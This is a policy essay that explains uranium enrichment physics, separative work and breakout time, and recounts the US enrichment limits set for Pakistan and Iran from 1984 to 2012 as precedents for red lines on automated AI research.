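# Nuclear enrichment levels and latency as precedents for gradual red lines

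## Enriched uranium, breakout time and red lines

A red line is a limit that one state declares for another, threatening punishment or force if the other crosses it. Some red lines follow a visible boundary, such as a border, while others mark a point on a continuous scale. Uranium enrichment is the best-known example of the second kind. An enrichment plant raises the share of one isotope in uranium by small steps, from the level in ore to the level in bombs, using the same kind of machine throughout. Since the 1980s, governments have picked enrichment percentages and warned first Pakistan and then Iran to stay below them. Can a state tie a threat to one of these percentages when each further step looks much like the one before?

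People who want to deter automated AI research face the same question about a different scale, the share of AI development that AI systems do themselves. A 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have rival states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and its advocates cite Iran as a working example. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such sabotage to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program and names fully automated AI research as an activity worth deterring. Critics use the same vocabulary. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting advanced AI development, warns of a very short "breakout" distance between acceptable uses of AI and a decisive advantage. It also predicts that AI's boost to researchers' speed will rise smoothly, with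 no obvious point at which a line is crossed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the breakout time of dangerous AI activities among its open research questions. These terms come from uranium enrichment, where they have fairly exact meanings.

### Isotopes, centrifuges and cascades

About 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which has three more neutrons and cannot sustain one. The enrichment level of a batch is the percentage of uranium-235 in it. Because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about one percent.

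Most enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp describe the machine in *Physics Today* (2008) as a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed about its long axis. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, a circulating flow carries the lighter ones towards one end, and scoops draw off two streams. One stream, the product, is slightly richer in uranium-235 than the feed, and the other, called the tails, is poorer.

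A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly and holds only a few grams of gas at a time. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in its product is typically 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in its tails, the depleted stream. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage sends its product up to the next stage and its tails back down. Adding machines to a stage increases the flow, and adding stages raises the enrichment level. Iran's standard cascade had 164 machines in 15 stages and enriched natural uranium to 3.5 percent, according to *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008). Even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach the enrichment levels used in weapons.

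Gas moves through a centrifuge cascade quickly. A stage can empty in less than an hour, and a whole cascade settles to a new feed within days. Operators of a fuel plant can therefore feed their low-enriched product back in and begin converting it to bomb material within days, a procedure that Wood, Glaser and Kemp call batch recycling. The older technology, gaseous diffusion, was easier for outsiders to detect and gave them more time to respond. Its separation factor was at most 1.004, so it needed many more stages, and its compressors drew about 10,000 watts per square meter. A centrifuge hall draws about 160, comparable to a food-services building, which is too little for infrared imaging to pick out.

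### What each level is for

Most reactors that generate electricity run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. This is too low for a practical bomb because the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction, grows as enrichment falls. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, the extra uranium soon makes a device too bulky to deliver practically.

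The main official boundary is 20 percent enrichment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, classes uranium below that level as low-enriched and anything at or above it as highly enriched. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, describe it as a "significant waypoint" on the path to weapons-grade material. Many research reactors use fuel just under the limit. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, reviewed the reasoning behind this choice, which balances two dangers. Higher enrichment brings fresh fuel closer to bomb material, but lower enrichment means the fuel contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium, another bomb material, inside the reactor.

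Physicists still disagree about where to set the civilian enrichment limit. Several companies plan power reactors that would run on uranium enriched to just below 20 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists says one of these, in Kemmerer, Wyoming, would need tons of this fuel. Kemp and colleagues have argued that such uranium could conceivably be used in a weapon without further enrichment, and that governments should lower the civilian limit to 10 or 12 percent. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found this argument unconvincing in several respects, and complained that Kemp's group had almost completely dismissed the drawbacks of a lower limit for reactor designers. They would set the limit by weighing risks against benefits, which would make it a matter of judgment as much as of physics.

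Power reactors have no use for uranium enriched to 60 percent. Outside weapons programs, demand for it comes from a few research reactors, isotope producers and naval reactors. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, judges 60 percent material directly usable in a crude nuclear device. Weapons designers usually want uranium enriched to about 90 percent, known as weapons-grade, because a bomb then needs less of it.

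### The work of separation

Enrichment firms measure effort in separative work units, or SWU. The unit goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who introduced it in an unpublished wartime paper of 1941, and to Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, who set out the theory in 1942. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, tells that history and gives the definition:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here F, P and W are the kilograms of feed, product and waste (the tails), and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. V is the value function:

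V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is the total value of the material that comes out minus the value of the material that went in. It has the dimension of mass, not energy.

A centrifuge separates the isotopes by an amount proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest in an even mixture and tiny when one isotope is rare. Engineers want a unit of work in which a machine does the same amount whatever mixture it holds. Glaser shows that this requirement fixes the curvature of V, V″(x) = 1/[x(1 − x)]², and the formula above is the standard solution. The curvature is about 20,000 at the concentration of natural uranium and 16 in an even mixture. Splitting a batch into two parts that differ by a tenth of a percentage point therefore takes more than a thousand times as much work at the natural concentration as in an even mixture.

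Since no uranium disappears on the way, two more equations hold, one for the total mass and one for the uranium-235 alone:

F = P + W and F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Together they give the feed for each kilogram of product, F/P = (x_P − x_W)/(x_F − x_W).

Producing 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, requires 0.897/0.00411, or about 218 kg, of feed, of which 217 kg leave as tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU. Repeating the calculation with richer feed, and the same product and tails, gives the work remaining from each enrichment level.

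| Starting material | Uranium needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Work still to do | Share of the 193 SWU already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711 percent) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0 |
| 3.67 percent | 27 kg | 69 SWU | 64 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98 percent |

The enrichment percentage alone badly understates how close a stockpile is to weapons grade. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, the limit in Iran's 2015 nuclear deal, covers about 3 of the 89 percentage points between ore and weapons grade but takes almost two-thirds of the work needed to get there. Enriching it to 20 percent covers about a fifth of the percentage points and takes nine-tenths of the work.

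An enrichment plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238 while the enrichment percentage is still low. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. The ratio falls to 26 to one at 3.67 percent enrichment, four to one at 20 percent, and about one to nine at 90 percent. Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, compares enrichment to looking for needles in a haystack that keeps shrinking.

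Glaser describes a real plant design with the same proportions, a Pakistani layout apparently meant for Libya that enriches uranium to 90 percent in four steps. It uses 3,936 machines to reach 3.5 percent, 1,312 more to reach 20 percent, 456 to reach 60 percent, and 128 to reach 90 percent. These steps take about 68, 23, 7 and 2 percent of the work. Each step multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a similar factor, between five and seven, so the number of stages changes little from one step to the next, but the flow of material falls sharply. For every kilogram of final product, 311 kg of uranium enters the bottom of the plant and 1.5 kg enters the top section.

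The figure of 193 SWU depends on the tails level, which the operator chooses. With tails at 0.2 percent, the plant extracts more uranium-235 from each kilogram of feed, so it needs less feed (176 kg) and more work (227 SWU). At 0.4 percent it needs 288 kg and 170 SWU. Bernstein compares this to making orange juice: when oranges are cheap, it makes sense to squeeze each one less and use more of them. His figures for uranium at 95 percent fall from 232 to 172 SWU when the tails level doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 percent. They are about 5 percent higher than the formula gives for a kilogram of uranium because they count the work per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product. The tails level has little effect on the shares in the table. As it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the share of the work already done at 3.67 percent enrichment falls from 66 to 63 percent, and the share at 20 percent enrichment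 stays within a point or so of 90.

A state with a large stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium could reach weapons grade faster by wasting more of it. If the last step discarded tails at 20 percent instead of 0.3 percent, each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium would use 1.75 kg of feed instead of 1.5, but take only 2.2 SWU instead of 4.5.

### Breakout time and what it leaves out

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it worked as fast as it could without trying to avoid detection. For "enough", analysts often use the IAEA's significant quantity, which its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment.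 The figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass. Bernstein estimates that an implosion weapon needs about 20 kg, so a competent builder might manage with less than the significant quantity.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) says breakout time depends on the program's enrichment capacity and on the mass and uranium-235 content of the stockpile it starts with. Suppose a state has 2,000 P-1 centrifuges, an early Pakistani type, each providing 2.5 SWU per year, for a total capacity of 5,000 SWU per year. By the formula, it would need about 13 months to make one significant quantity from natural uranium, about 140 days from uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, about 37 days from 20 percent, and about nine days from 60 percent. Wood, Glaser and Kemp likewise estimate that breakout is about three times faster from enriched feed than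 from natural uranium.

Those times assume that the state holds about 740 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, 126 kg at 20 percent, or 42 kg at 60 percent. With only 20 kg at 60 percent, it would have to make up the difference with less enriched uranium, and breakout would take more than nine days. Adding centrifuges shortens each time proportionally, until refilling and re-piping the cascades, which the formula ignores, takes up most of the wait.

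A large stock of enriched uranium can also make it unnecessary to reconfigure the centrifuge cascades. Glaser compared two ways of using roughly 2,000 P-1 machines on uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. Linking the cascades into one tall plant yields 88.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium per year and consumes 32 kg of feed per kilogram of product. Batch recycling, which leaves the piping unchanged, yields 105 to 110 kg per year but consumes 90 kg of feed per kilogram. Batch recycling is inefficient when the feed is natural uranium, requiring 387 SWU per kilogram of product compared with 165 for the linked plant. With a large stock of reactor-grade uranium, however, it is the faster method, and it requires no reconstruction that an inspector might notice.

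So two states at very different enrichment levels can be equally close to a significant quantity. One has the example's capacity of 5,000 SWU per year and 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent. The other has never enriched above 3.67 percent, but it has 740 kg of enriched uranium and a capacity of 76,000 SWU per year. Both are about nine days away. The second state's capacity is less than a single large power reactor requires, which is some 120,000 SWU per year. A plant big enough to supply such a reactor could in principle make a significant quantity from natural uranium in 16 days. Wood, Glaser and Kemp therefore expect their favored remedy, keeping enriched stocks away from the site in a form unsuited to re-enrichment, to work only for small plants.

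The IAEA's categories change abruptly at 20 percent enrichment. A significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235 below that level and 25 kg at or above it, so about 380 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent counts the same as 125 kg at 20 percent. The agency's estimates of conversion time, the time needed to turn material into finished metal components, also change there, from three to twelve months below 20 percent to one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium. Inspectorates need a rule for planning visits, and one with a step is easier to apply than a curve. But the step is a feature of the rule, since the separative work required increases smoothly through 20 percent.

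Breakout time covers only the production of the nuclear material for a bomb. Turning that material into a working explosive device is called weaponization and requires different skills. Engineers have to convert the uranium to metal and machine it to shape, build explosives and detonators that compress it evenly and fast enough, and, if the bomb is to travel on a missile, fit it into a reentry vehicle. The IAEA's conversion times also exclude most of this work, because the IAEA assumes that the facilities exist, the processes have been tested, and the non-nuclear parts are ready. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), American estimates of how long Iran would need for a weapon have included both the time to produce the uranium and the time to complete the remaining steps to an implosion device fit for a test.

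Enrichment and weapon design can advance separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that Iran's expansion of enrichment after 2019 shortened its breakout time, but also that US intelligence judged in 2025 that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". Enrichment is easier to verify, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium, while a test of detonators involves no nuclear material. Governments that want an early warning therefore tend to watch enrichment, even though breakout time leaves out the work of turning the uranium into a bomb. Wood, Glaser and Kemp thought this omission tolerable because they considered the centrifuge plant the most significant step and believed a state could work out the other details quickly.

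### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Any state with a nuclear industry has some of the technology and skills needed to build a bomb. This capacity is called nuclear latency, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* treats it as a spectrum. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor that runs on low-enriched fuel is near the low end, while a country with large enrichment plants, experts in the relevant explosives and missiles that could carry a warhead is near the high end. A state can have high latency without intending to build a bomb. Germany and the Netherlands, which are partners with Britain in the enrichment company Urenco, have had considerable latency for decades, and neither is expected to build one.

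A state hedges when it deliberately builds or keeps the option of making a bomb without making one. The article uses Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran's phrase for this, "latency with intent". Its main example is Iran after 2003, which had halted a dedicated weapons program but kept improving its centrifuges. Outside governments have difficulty telling hedging from an ambitious fuel program because both can use the same buildings. Wood, Glaser and Kemp point out that a plant for a single commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and that a state with reactors, or only plans for them, can justify having such a plant by citing security of fuel supply. Buying fuel abroad is often cheaper, but they estimate that even a national plant at triple the market price would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power. A high price is therefore weak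 evidence of what the plant is for.

A threshold state is one that could build a bomb soon after deciding to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* uses the term but acknowledges that it has no agreed technical definition. "Soon" may mean weeks for the uranium or many months for a deliverable weapon. The article places Iran at the threshold by October 2023, when it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Another analyst could put the threshold somewhere else without getting any fact wrong, so it is an awkward basis for a threat.

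### Safeguards and the choice of a limit

Outsiders get much of what they know about a nuclear program from safeguards, the inspections and accounts the IAEA uses to check that a state keeps its nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors compare records, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. A plant manager might remove a little uranium every month in the hope that no single loss stands out. The agency calls this protracted diversion and looks for it by drawing up a balance of everything that entered and left the plant over a period. Safeguards cannot physically stop a state from diverting material, but they are meant to deter it through the risk of early detection and to give other governments time to act.

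With a large centrifuge plant, a state may complete breakout before other governments have agreed on a response. It may also have a second, undeclared plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that a 500-square-meter hall could hold enough centrifuges to turn reactor-grade uranium into about 90 kg of weapons-grade material per year, and that satellite images alone would not reveal it. Published breakout times are therefore estimates for only the centrifuges that analysts know about.

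According to MIRI, a red line is usable only if the deterring state can monitor it, communicate it clearly, and be sure that the unwanted act is impossible without crossing it. An invasion of Taiwan, MIRI's example of an implicit American red line, meets these conditions fairly well, since there is little doubt about whether troops have landed. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that so much precision is necessary. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the US power grid. This suggests that a vague threat can deter an extreme act. It is weaker evidence that a vague threat can hold a limit partway through a gradual process, where a rival can try one more small step and see what happens, a practice known as salami tactics.

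An enrichment level is easy to announce, and inspectors with access can measure it from a sample. But a state can stay below the announced percentage and still shorten its breakout time to days by adding centrifuges and enriched uranium, and it can build a crude device without ever reaching 90 percent. A limit on breakout time would be closer to what governments fear, but breakout time has to be calculated. Competent analysts can disagree about centrifuge performance, the tails level, how many kilograms of uranium a bomb requires and the chance of a hidden plant, and the state facing the red line can dispute every one of those inputs.

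## Enrichment limits set for Pakistan and Iran, 1984 to 2009

### Reagan's 5 percent limit

Pakistan started building a centrifuge plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in the 1970s. The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred American aid to countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that enriched uranium for bombs, and in 1979 the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan under it. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for aid to the Afghan resistance. According to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), the incoming Reagan administration worked with Congress in 1981 to waive the amendment for five years. Congress kept only the condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon.

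In December 1982 Reagan gave four narrower limits to General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler. Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or separate plutonium outside inspection. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* dates the fifth limit, a 5 percent cap on enrichment, to September 1984. Zia had confirmed that February that Pakistan had already reached that level, according to MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986), and by late August he had told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that it would go no higher.

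American officials wanted Zia's promise in writing but disagreed about what to threaten if he broke it. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes the competing drafts. The Pentagon preferred to warn of the "gravest impact", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted an explicit threat to end aid. The agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, told Reagan that softer wording risked "misleading Zia to expect that our assistance will continue" even if he began stockpiling weapons.

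Reagan signed the letter on 12 September 1984. *Ziaul Haq broke promise to US on uranium enrichment*, in The Express Tribune, quotes him thanking Zia for assuring Hinton "that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above the five per cent level". Reagan added that going higher would have "the same significance" as the activities he had ruled out earlier, and the same implications for the security relationship. He did not state a penalty in the letter, but Zia could infer one, because Reagan had warned in 1982 that Pakistan would lose its aid if it carried out some of those activities.

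In his reply of 7 November, Zia denied any intention of making a bomb and did not mention the 5 percent limit. Michael Armacost, the under secretary of state, still thought the earlier promise was good enough. John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, wrote in a note that he had "tried to disabuse him of this warm feeling". The note wrongly gave the limit as 3 percent. Four months later the administration told Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

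By 1986 American officials had evidence that Pakistan had passed the 5 percent limit, although the released documents do not show when this happened. Press reports that year cited US intelligence that Pakistan could enrich to 93 percent. On 16 June Adelman wrote to the White House that Pakistan was enriching uranium to a level high enough for "one or more nuclear devices" and that Zia had "lied to us again". In July Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, reaffirmed the 5 percent commitment to reporters in Washington. When Armacost told Zia in August 1987 that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 percent, Zia laughed off the charge and said that the Americans "will have to accept my word".

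### The Pressler certifications

In 1985 Congress wrote a different limit into law. Senator John Glenn and others wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies won a weaker text, the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Under this law, Pakistan could enrich to any level without forcing a cut-off of aid, as long as the president could certify that it had no finished device.

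Reagan certified in the fall of 1986 and again on 17 December 1987. That same day, a jury convicted Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani national, over an attempt to buy special steel and beryllium for his country's nuclear program. Another law, the Solarz Amendment, required the president to stop aid to governments that procured such goods illegally. Reagan invoked it in January 1988 but waived the aid cutoff in the same decision, citing national security.

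President George H. W. Bush repeated the statutory certification on 5 October 1989 in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989). He did not repeat it in October 1990, and aid stopped. In 1995, Senator Larry Pressler told the Senate that 28 F-16 aircraft Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995).

Aid to Pakistan ended under the law on possession, not as a punishment for passing 5 percent. Bush (1990), *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, dated 28 March, had waived the Symington Amendment, the law on enrichment, until April 1991, so that law still permitted aid on the day aid ended.

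### Why Washington did not enforce the limit

Reagan did not enforce the limit on Pakistan mainly because of the war in Afghanistan. In 1987 the State Department warned Congress that a hasty response to the Pervez case would weaken his hand in talks with Moscow. The CIA had argued in September 1985 that if the United States cut aid, Zia would do less for the Afghan resistance and work harder on the bomb. Reagan never made Zia choose between enrichment and American weapons, though Adelman thought Zia might give way if he had to.

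The size of the penalty also made it hard to use. Representative James Leach, who favored partial sanctions, said that the Solarz Amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". In a review by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Andrew Coe argued that American inducements failed because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it stopped. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* asserts that Washington indicated to Pakistan in 1985 that the certifications would continue for as long as the aid package did, which would mean the threat was empty before Reagan signed the first one.

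The war is not the whole explanation, because Bush certified again nearly eight months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Officials later acknowledged that they had known by then that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier limits.

Uncertain intelligence affected the Pressler certifications more than the 5 percent limit. Armacost probably thought the evidence on enrichment was strong, since he confronted Zia with a figure above 90 percent. It was harder to establish whether Pakistan had a finished bomb. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency passed on a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a weapon that October, which the agency was still trying to confirm. In a July 1986 briefing book, the State Department estimated that Kahuta at full capacity could supply several devices a year, but judged that Pakistan "does not possess a device".

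No one had arranged to verify Pakistan's promise not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. When Representative Stephen Solarz asked for independent verification in May 1986, Pakistani officials called it an unacceptable intrusion on their sovereignty. The U.S. arms control agency was still proposing technical means of verification in August 1987, almost three years after Reagan's letter.

Under the 5 percent limit, Pakistan could also have done most of the enrichment for a bomb while keeping its word. With tails at 0.3 percent, enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes about 71 percent of the separative work needed to reach 90 percent, and Reagan's letter set no limit on centrifuges or stockpiles.

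Reagan had set Pakistan five limits, which made it easier to excuse the breach of one. Each time Pakistan advanced, American officials could still point to a limit that it had not reached. In the spring of 1987, almost ten months after Adelman reported enrichment above 5 percent, Richard Murphy, an assistant secretary of state, wrote that Zia had "approached a threshold". In January 1988 the White House praised "crucial nonproliferation criteria which Pakistan continues to honor", which the National Security Archive reads as an indirect reference to the five limits.

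Rabinowitz and Miller argue in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* that the United States tried to prevent a Pakistani bomb and, when that failed, to prevent testing and weaponization. They dispute the common view that it did little to stop Pakistan. The United States had more success on testing, since Pakistan did not test until 1998. But Pakistan may have lost little by not testing. A marginal note on a June 1985 State Department paper suggests that Energy Department experts thought Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapons technology without a nuclear test.

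### Iran and the demand for zero

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors who visited in February 2003 found a pilot plant designed for about 1,000 centrifuges and underground halls intended for some 50,000. Unlike Pakistan, Iran belonged to the NPT, so it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and had accepted safeguards. But it also claimed a right under the treaty to enrich for peaceful purposes.

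George W. Bush's administration wanted no enrichment in Iran. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran, which agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment temporarily. The two sides soon disagreed about what the suspension covered, because Iran went on making centrifuge parts. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 extended the suspension to those parts. Iran immediately asked to exempt 20 centrifuges for research, but dropped the request when the Europeans objected. In March 2005 it proposed to install 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz under inspection, and the Europeans refused that too. Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step that produces feed gas for centrifuges, in August 2005. It restarted enrichment early in 2006, and that April it announced that a cascade of 164 centrifuges had enriched uranium to 3.5 percent.

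In a National Intelligence Estimate released in December 2007, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. They defined the program as weapon design, weaponization and secret enrichment work, excluding the declared plant at Natanz. The IAEA's final assessment in 2015 was broadly similar. It found a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and some scattered activities afterwards, but no credible sign of weapons work after 2009.

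The American intelligence agencies credited international scrutiny and pressure for Iran's halt in bomb design. This is plausible because the halt followed the exposure of Natanz, but it also followed the American invasion of Iraq and coincided with the European talks, and no outsider can separate those causes with confidence. The finding made policy awkward because Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which other governments had told it to stop. Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

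By then the Security Council had made the demand for zero enrichment legally binding. Resolution 1696, of July 2006, required Iran to suspend all enrichment-related activity, including research. Formally, the suspension was indefinite rather than permanent, and the major powers' offer that June had allowed for a review once the IAEA had resolved its questions. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 and added to them in March 2007 and March 2008. Iran kept installing centrifuges and had almost 3,000 at Natanz by November 2007, about the number it had proposed in 2005.

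The dispute then shifted to quantity, although the resolutions did not change. In May 2007 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran had largely learned how to enrich and that diplomats should concentrate on keeping it from industrial scale. In 2008 the major powers offered a six-week "freeze for freeze", in which they would add no sanctions if Iran added no centrifuges. Iran would have kept running its existing machines while preliminary talks began. By November 2009 it had installed nearly 8,700 centrifuges, of which about 3,900 were enriching. Its stock of low-enriched uranium contained roughly 1,200 kg of uranium, about one and a half times the amount needed, after further enrichment, for one significant quantity. Negotiators that autumn were discussing how much of this stock Iran might send abroad in exchange for reactor fuel.

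No government had clearly threatened to use force if Iran enriched uranium at all. Barack Obama said the United States would not allow Iran to develop a nuclear weapon, a position the Carnegie Endowment (2012) traces to the 2008 primaries. His administration did not define the point at which Iran would have developed one. Iran thus faced sanctions for any enrichment and a possible attack for building a bomb, which left it wide room to expand its program in between.

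### A private number and a public zero

Reagan's limit soon became public when news of his letter leaked in October 1984, and Junejo publicly repeated the commitment in 1986. But Reagan had not publicly promised to punish a breach, so he could overlook one without breaking his word. Zia's pledge not to "embarrass" the president suited both men. According to the Wilson Center, top officials put the relationship with Pakistan ahead of nonproliferation as long as there was no public controversy.

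The Security Council could not overlook Iran's breach in the same way. The IAEA regularly published new counts of centrifuges and uranium, and three rounds of sanctions followed. The demand for zero was easy to understand and, at declared sites, easy to check. But once Iran had broken it, 164 centrifuges violated the rule as much as 8,700 did, so any government that wanted to treat the larger number as worse had to invent a second limit.

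A limit of 3,000 centrifuges might have worked better if the Europeans had accepted it in 2005. It would at least have been lower than the number Iran had four years later. Opponents of any enrichment made the serious objection that a permitted plant would train engineers and give cover for purchases meant for a hidden one. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

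Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a red line and that policymakers favor tangible indicators over a state's goals. Iran's halt to weapons work in 2003 supports his argument, since its centrifuge count rose afterward. But American agencies announced the halt four years later and could not be sure it would last, whereas inspectors could count centrifuges every few months.

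Both limits also came late, after each state had invested heavily in enrichment. By Miller's count, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases in which a nuclear weapons program was already under way. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the review by Saunders and colleagues, attributes the low figure to selection, because governments that fear sanctions tend not to start programs and those that do start are the most determined. The failures in Pakistan and Iran are therefore poor evidence about states that might have been deterred before they built anything.

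## The 20 percent line and the nuclear deal, 2010 to 2015

### Fuel for the Tehran reactor

A small research reactor in Tehran helps make medical isotopes and runs on fuel enriched to about 20 percent. In the autumn of 2009, negotiators discussed a proposal for Iran to send most of its 3.5 percent enriched uranium abroad in return for finished fuel for this reactor. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on the proposal, but opposition inside Iran blocked it, according to *Iranian Nuclear Question and Israel's Threat Perceptions*, a paper from the Indian defense institute IDSA.

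In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20 percent itself, at its pilot plant in Natanz. This raised the share of the separative work already done toward weapons grade from a little under two-thirds to about nine-tenths. The Security Council responded in June 2010 with Resolution 1929, which greatly expanded the sanctions. According to IDSA's account of his autobiography, Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, considered attacking Iran that year but dropped the plan because the heads of his security services opposed it. Iran began enriching to almost 20 percent at Fordow as well in December 2011.

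The reactor made a harsher response difficult to justify. It needed 20 percent fuel, and the six powers had just offered to supply some. Iran's enrichment to 3.5 percent already violated the Security Council's ban on all enrichment, so going to 20 percent broke no new rule. Inspectors kept confirming that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. In June 2012 Iran put some of its own 20 percent fuel into the reactor's core, according to an IAEA report circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2012) of 30 August.

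As the stock grew, though, the reactor's fuel needs accounted for a smaller share of it. In August 2013 the core held 33 fuel assemblies, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2013). A year earlier the agency had listed the assemblies at 1 to 1.3 kg of uranium each, so a full core holds about 40 kg. By August 2013 Iran had produced about 250 kg of uranium at the 20 percent level. The head of its atomic energy organization had said in 2011 that the country would build four or five more research reactors, a plan that could be used to justify almost any quantity.

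Even the 20 percent line was less exact in a working plant than on paper. In 2012 inspectors found particles at Fordow enriched above 20 percent. The IAEA judged Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with its own assessment, and the uranium in the product cylinder measured 19.2 percent. Iran and the agency then discussed how to avoid such "transient enrichment levels". A government that had promised to bomb at the first trace above 20 percent would have had to decide whether a brief fluctuation in a cascade counted.

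### Netanyahu's line

Netanyahu instead drew his line on the quantity of 20 percent material. He spoke at the United Nations on 27 September 2012, using a red marker and a cartoon drawing of a bomb. *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (Netanyahu, 2012), the transcript, divides Iran's path into three stages: enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb, then enough medium-enriched, then enough highly enriched. He said Iran had finished the first stage and would finish the second by the next spring or summer. After that, he said, it would need only a few months, possibly weeks, to have the uranium for its first bomb. He drew the line before the end of the second stage.

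Netanyahu drew the line at enrichment because enrichment plants were the only nuclear installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target". He compared enriched uranium to gunpowder and the detonator to a fuse. Iran could build a detonator in perhaps a few months, he said, in a workshop the size of a classroom that others might never find, but enriching the uranium took years and large plants. He did not say outright that Israel would attack if Iran crossed the line. He predicted that Iran would back down and that this would give sanctions and diplomacy more time.

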